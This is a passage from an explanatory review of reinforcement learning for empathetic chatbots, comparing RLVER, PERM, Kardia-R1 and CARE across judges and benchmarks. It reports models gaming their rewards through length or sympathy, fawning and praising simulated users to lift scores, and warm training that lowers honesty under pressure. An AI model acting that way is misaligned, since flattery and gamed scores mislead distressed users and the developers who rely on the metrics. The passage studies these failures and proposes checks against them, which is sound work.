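Judges can also learn shortcuts during their own training. The team trained the empathy judge with reinforcement learning, multiplying its reward for a correct verdict by a score for its reasoning. When they rewarded the verdict alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum while performance on held-out examples fell. This experiment seems to concern the judge and not the chatbot, but the same pattern is worth looking for in both.

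Other teams report milder versions of this problem. When Wang and colleagues removed the bystander penalty from PERM, warmth on the benchmark EQ-Bench3 rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but practical emotional intelligence fell from 13.4 to 12.5. They describe replies from models trained with a weak penalty or none as "ingratiating or fawning". The benchmark's overall score was 66.2 with a fifth of the usual penalty and 66.6 with the full one, so a developer watching only that score could easily have missed the fawning.

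The main evidence against reward hacking in RLVER is that higher emotion scores did not simply follow longer replies. That rules out the shortcut that worked on WorldPM, but not others. During training, the model praised users much more often, and the simulated users' emotion scores began to rise when they were praised. Wang and colleagues see this as a move towards genuine empathy, but flattery would produce the same curves, and the stock phrasing that readers tend to like might too.

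### What helps, and how much

Zhang and colleagues tried two changes to WorldPM's reward, which delayed the hacking but didn't remove the flaw in WorldPM itself. The first rewarded a reply for beating a fixed reference reply, instead of using its raw score. This delayed the hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. The second made the reward a yes or no instead of a probability, which delayed the hacking further. A yes-or-no reward makes sense because a reply that already beats the reference earns nothing for extra length or sympathy, but it also gives the model no reason to improve beyond that point.

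Making the simulated user harder to please is less promising. RLVER also reports training models with simulated users who hid their feelings and accepted fewer suggestions. On a test with these reserved users, the best model trained with them scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for the best model trained with ordinary users. The paper suggests that the reserved users may have given too little feedback for the model to learn from.

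An easy precaution is to score samples throughout training with a second judge whose scores are not used as the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the second judge's scores fall, training has gone too far. Tracking reply length and the most common phrases would catch the crudest ways of gaming the reward without any judge.

Some rewards do harm for the simpler reason that they measure something else. Yuan and colleagues first trained their models to copy example conversations, then used reinforcement learning. For their version of Qwen2.5-7B, copying raised the empathy score from 2.59 to 3.74 out of 5, and the Kardia-R1 reward added just 0.05. When they used a general-purpose reward model instead, empathy fell to 3.10 and accuracy on emotion labels dropped from 66% to 45%. Because the Kardia-R1 reward added so little, the study provides little evidence of how that reward would hold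 up under heavier optimisation.

### Empathy training and the truth

A reply can also become warmer by becoming less honest. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to copy conversations rewritten in a warmer tone, and in 2025 they argued that training models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic.

Shi and colleagues point out that training a model on the same conversations in their original tone also changes it. To separate that change from the effect of the warm tone, they trained three models on 15,870 conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table shows the results for the one they call DeepSeek-R1.

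| Test | Before training | Original tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (0–1) | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Factual recall (0–1) | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Honesty under pressure (0–1) | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Empathy in counselling answers (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

Training on the original replies did more damage than training on the warm ones, so warmth can't be the main cause of these losses. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long casual conversations and tests that mostly ask single factual questions. Results for the other two models are less consistent, but training on the original tone often did as much harm as training on the warm one.

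Their next experiment supports the title of the paper less well. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that matched the tests, and had GPT-4o answer each one either warmly throughout or in a tone suited to the task, such as firm for a user seeking agreement. Warm training now left factual recall in Llama 3.1 unchanged. But honesty under pressure, which is whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pushes it to, fell in all three models:

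| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The test had only 125 questions, so the 0.07 gap between the two tones for DeepSeek-R1 could be chance, but the gaps for the other two models are harder to dismiss. The cause is still uncertain because this dataset had no neutral version and a firm answer differs from a warm one in content as well as tone. These results suggest that empathy training need not reduce a model's knowledge, but that uniform warmth may make the model less likely to stick to correct answers. For someone in distress who wants to hear that a bad plan is a good one, that matters more than a loss of knowledge.

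These models were trained to imitate examples rather than to maximize a reward, so the results apply only indirectly to systems such as RLVER. In RLVER's own tests, mathematics, coding and instruction-following skills survived training almost intact, but those tests don't involve a user who wants the wrong answer.

### Retesting with other judges

In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (September 2026) retested all three designs alongside their own, CARE. CARE writes a new rubric for every turn, giving more weight to comfort, understanding or help with action depending on what the person seems to need. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then scores the replies against that rubric.

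All the systems in the table started from the same version of Qwen2.5-7B. Three judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored them on three benchmarks. SentientBench uses the kind of simulated user that RLVER was trained on, EQ-Bench3 is the test the PERM paper used, and EMPA, described earlier, tracks a client's remaining needs. Each cell gives the smallest and largest of the three judges' score changes from the starting model.

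| System | SentientBench | EQ-Bench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVER | +33 to +46 | 0 to +2 | −4 to +11 |
| Kardia-R1 | +16 to +32 | −19 to −8 | −11 to −3 |
| PERM | −5 to +2 | +3 to +7 | −6 to +2 |
| RLVER with CARE's reward | +65 to +91 | +6 to +16 | +15 to +80 |

RLVER's gain remained when the judge changed but hardly carried over to EQ-Bench3, while PERM's gain appeared only on EQ-Bench3. Each model had apparently learned something real about one kind of test. Some of the poor results may have other causes. PERM was trained on single replies, while SentientBench and EMPA use long conversations, and Kardia-R1 was trained on very short replies in an unusual format. The team that ran the comparison also had a competing system. But the PERM team, using a different judging setup, had also found that RLVER's gain on EQ-Bench3 was small, at less than two points.

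One of the judges used to evaluate CARE, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, comes from the same family as the model that supplied CARE's reward. If CARE had merely learned to produce replies that DeepSeek models score highly, its lead should be largest under that judge. On EMPA, its lead over the strongest earlier method, MICA, was 44 points under DeepSeek, 55 under Gemini and 13 under GPT-5.5. This is good evidence against simple family favouritism, but it also shows that the size of an improvement depends heavily on the judge.

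However, even a judge from another company was scoring CARE on what it had been trained to do, because CARE's reward and EMPA divide support into the same three needs. On EQ-Bench3, which divides emotional intelligence differently, CARE's lead over the best earlier method was only 3 to 8 points out of 100. All three judges gave CARE lower scores than MICA for warmth but higher scores for depth of insight, so CARE had not simply learned to express more sympathy.

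Huang and colleagues also asked 15 people with backgrounds in psychology to choose between anonymous replies from CARE, MICA and RLVER. Excluding ties, they chose CARE 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. This supports CARE but doesn't fit the automatic scores for the other two. On SentientBench, DeepSeek scored MICA 79 and RLVER 47, and the other two judges ranked them in the same order. The people judged individual replies while the automatic judges scored whole conversations, so both results could be right. But much of MICA's lead may also have meant nothing to human readers.

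CARE's reward matches human preferences only moderately well. On 166 pairs of replies that people had compared, its rubric favoured the reply they preferred in 59% of pairs, the other reply in 29%, and neither in 12%. A model trained on this reward then scored between 91 and 99 out of 100 on SentientBench.

### Checks that would show real improvement

The easiest check is to score the model with a judge that wasn't used in training, but the rubric and simulated clients should also be different. It would have been hard to spot that RLVER's gains were narrow if the new judges had scored only SentientBench.

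Clinicians provide a stronger check if they compare a trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning, without knowing which is which. Most existing human tests don't make this comparison. In the Kardia-R1 study, three psychology experts preferred the trained model to GPT-4o and to a specialised counselling model, but they didn't compare it with the version trained only to imitate examples. A language model settled any disagreements the experts couldn't resolve. For PERM, 68 members of the public did compare the trained model with its starting point, and on everyday situations they preferred it for empathy 62.5% of the time. When they compared it with a model trained with a general-purpose reward, they preferred it for empathy 50% of the time. Human checks would be more useful on whole conversations than on single replies. They matter even when a score has clearly moved, as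 it did for the steered replies described earlier, because readers may not notice the change.

The most direct evidence would come from a trial with people who use the chatbot. Researchers could randomly assign consenting users to the original or the trained model, then ask a month later whether they had opened the letters, talked to the sister or sought professional help. Ratings given straight after a chat are easier to collect, but they would favour a flattering model for the same reasons that a simulated user's ratings do. The trial would also need to record harmful advice and false reassurance, because a user who feels comforted may be unable to tell that the reply was wrong.
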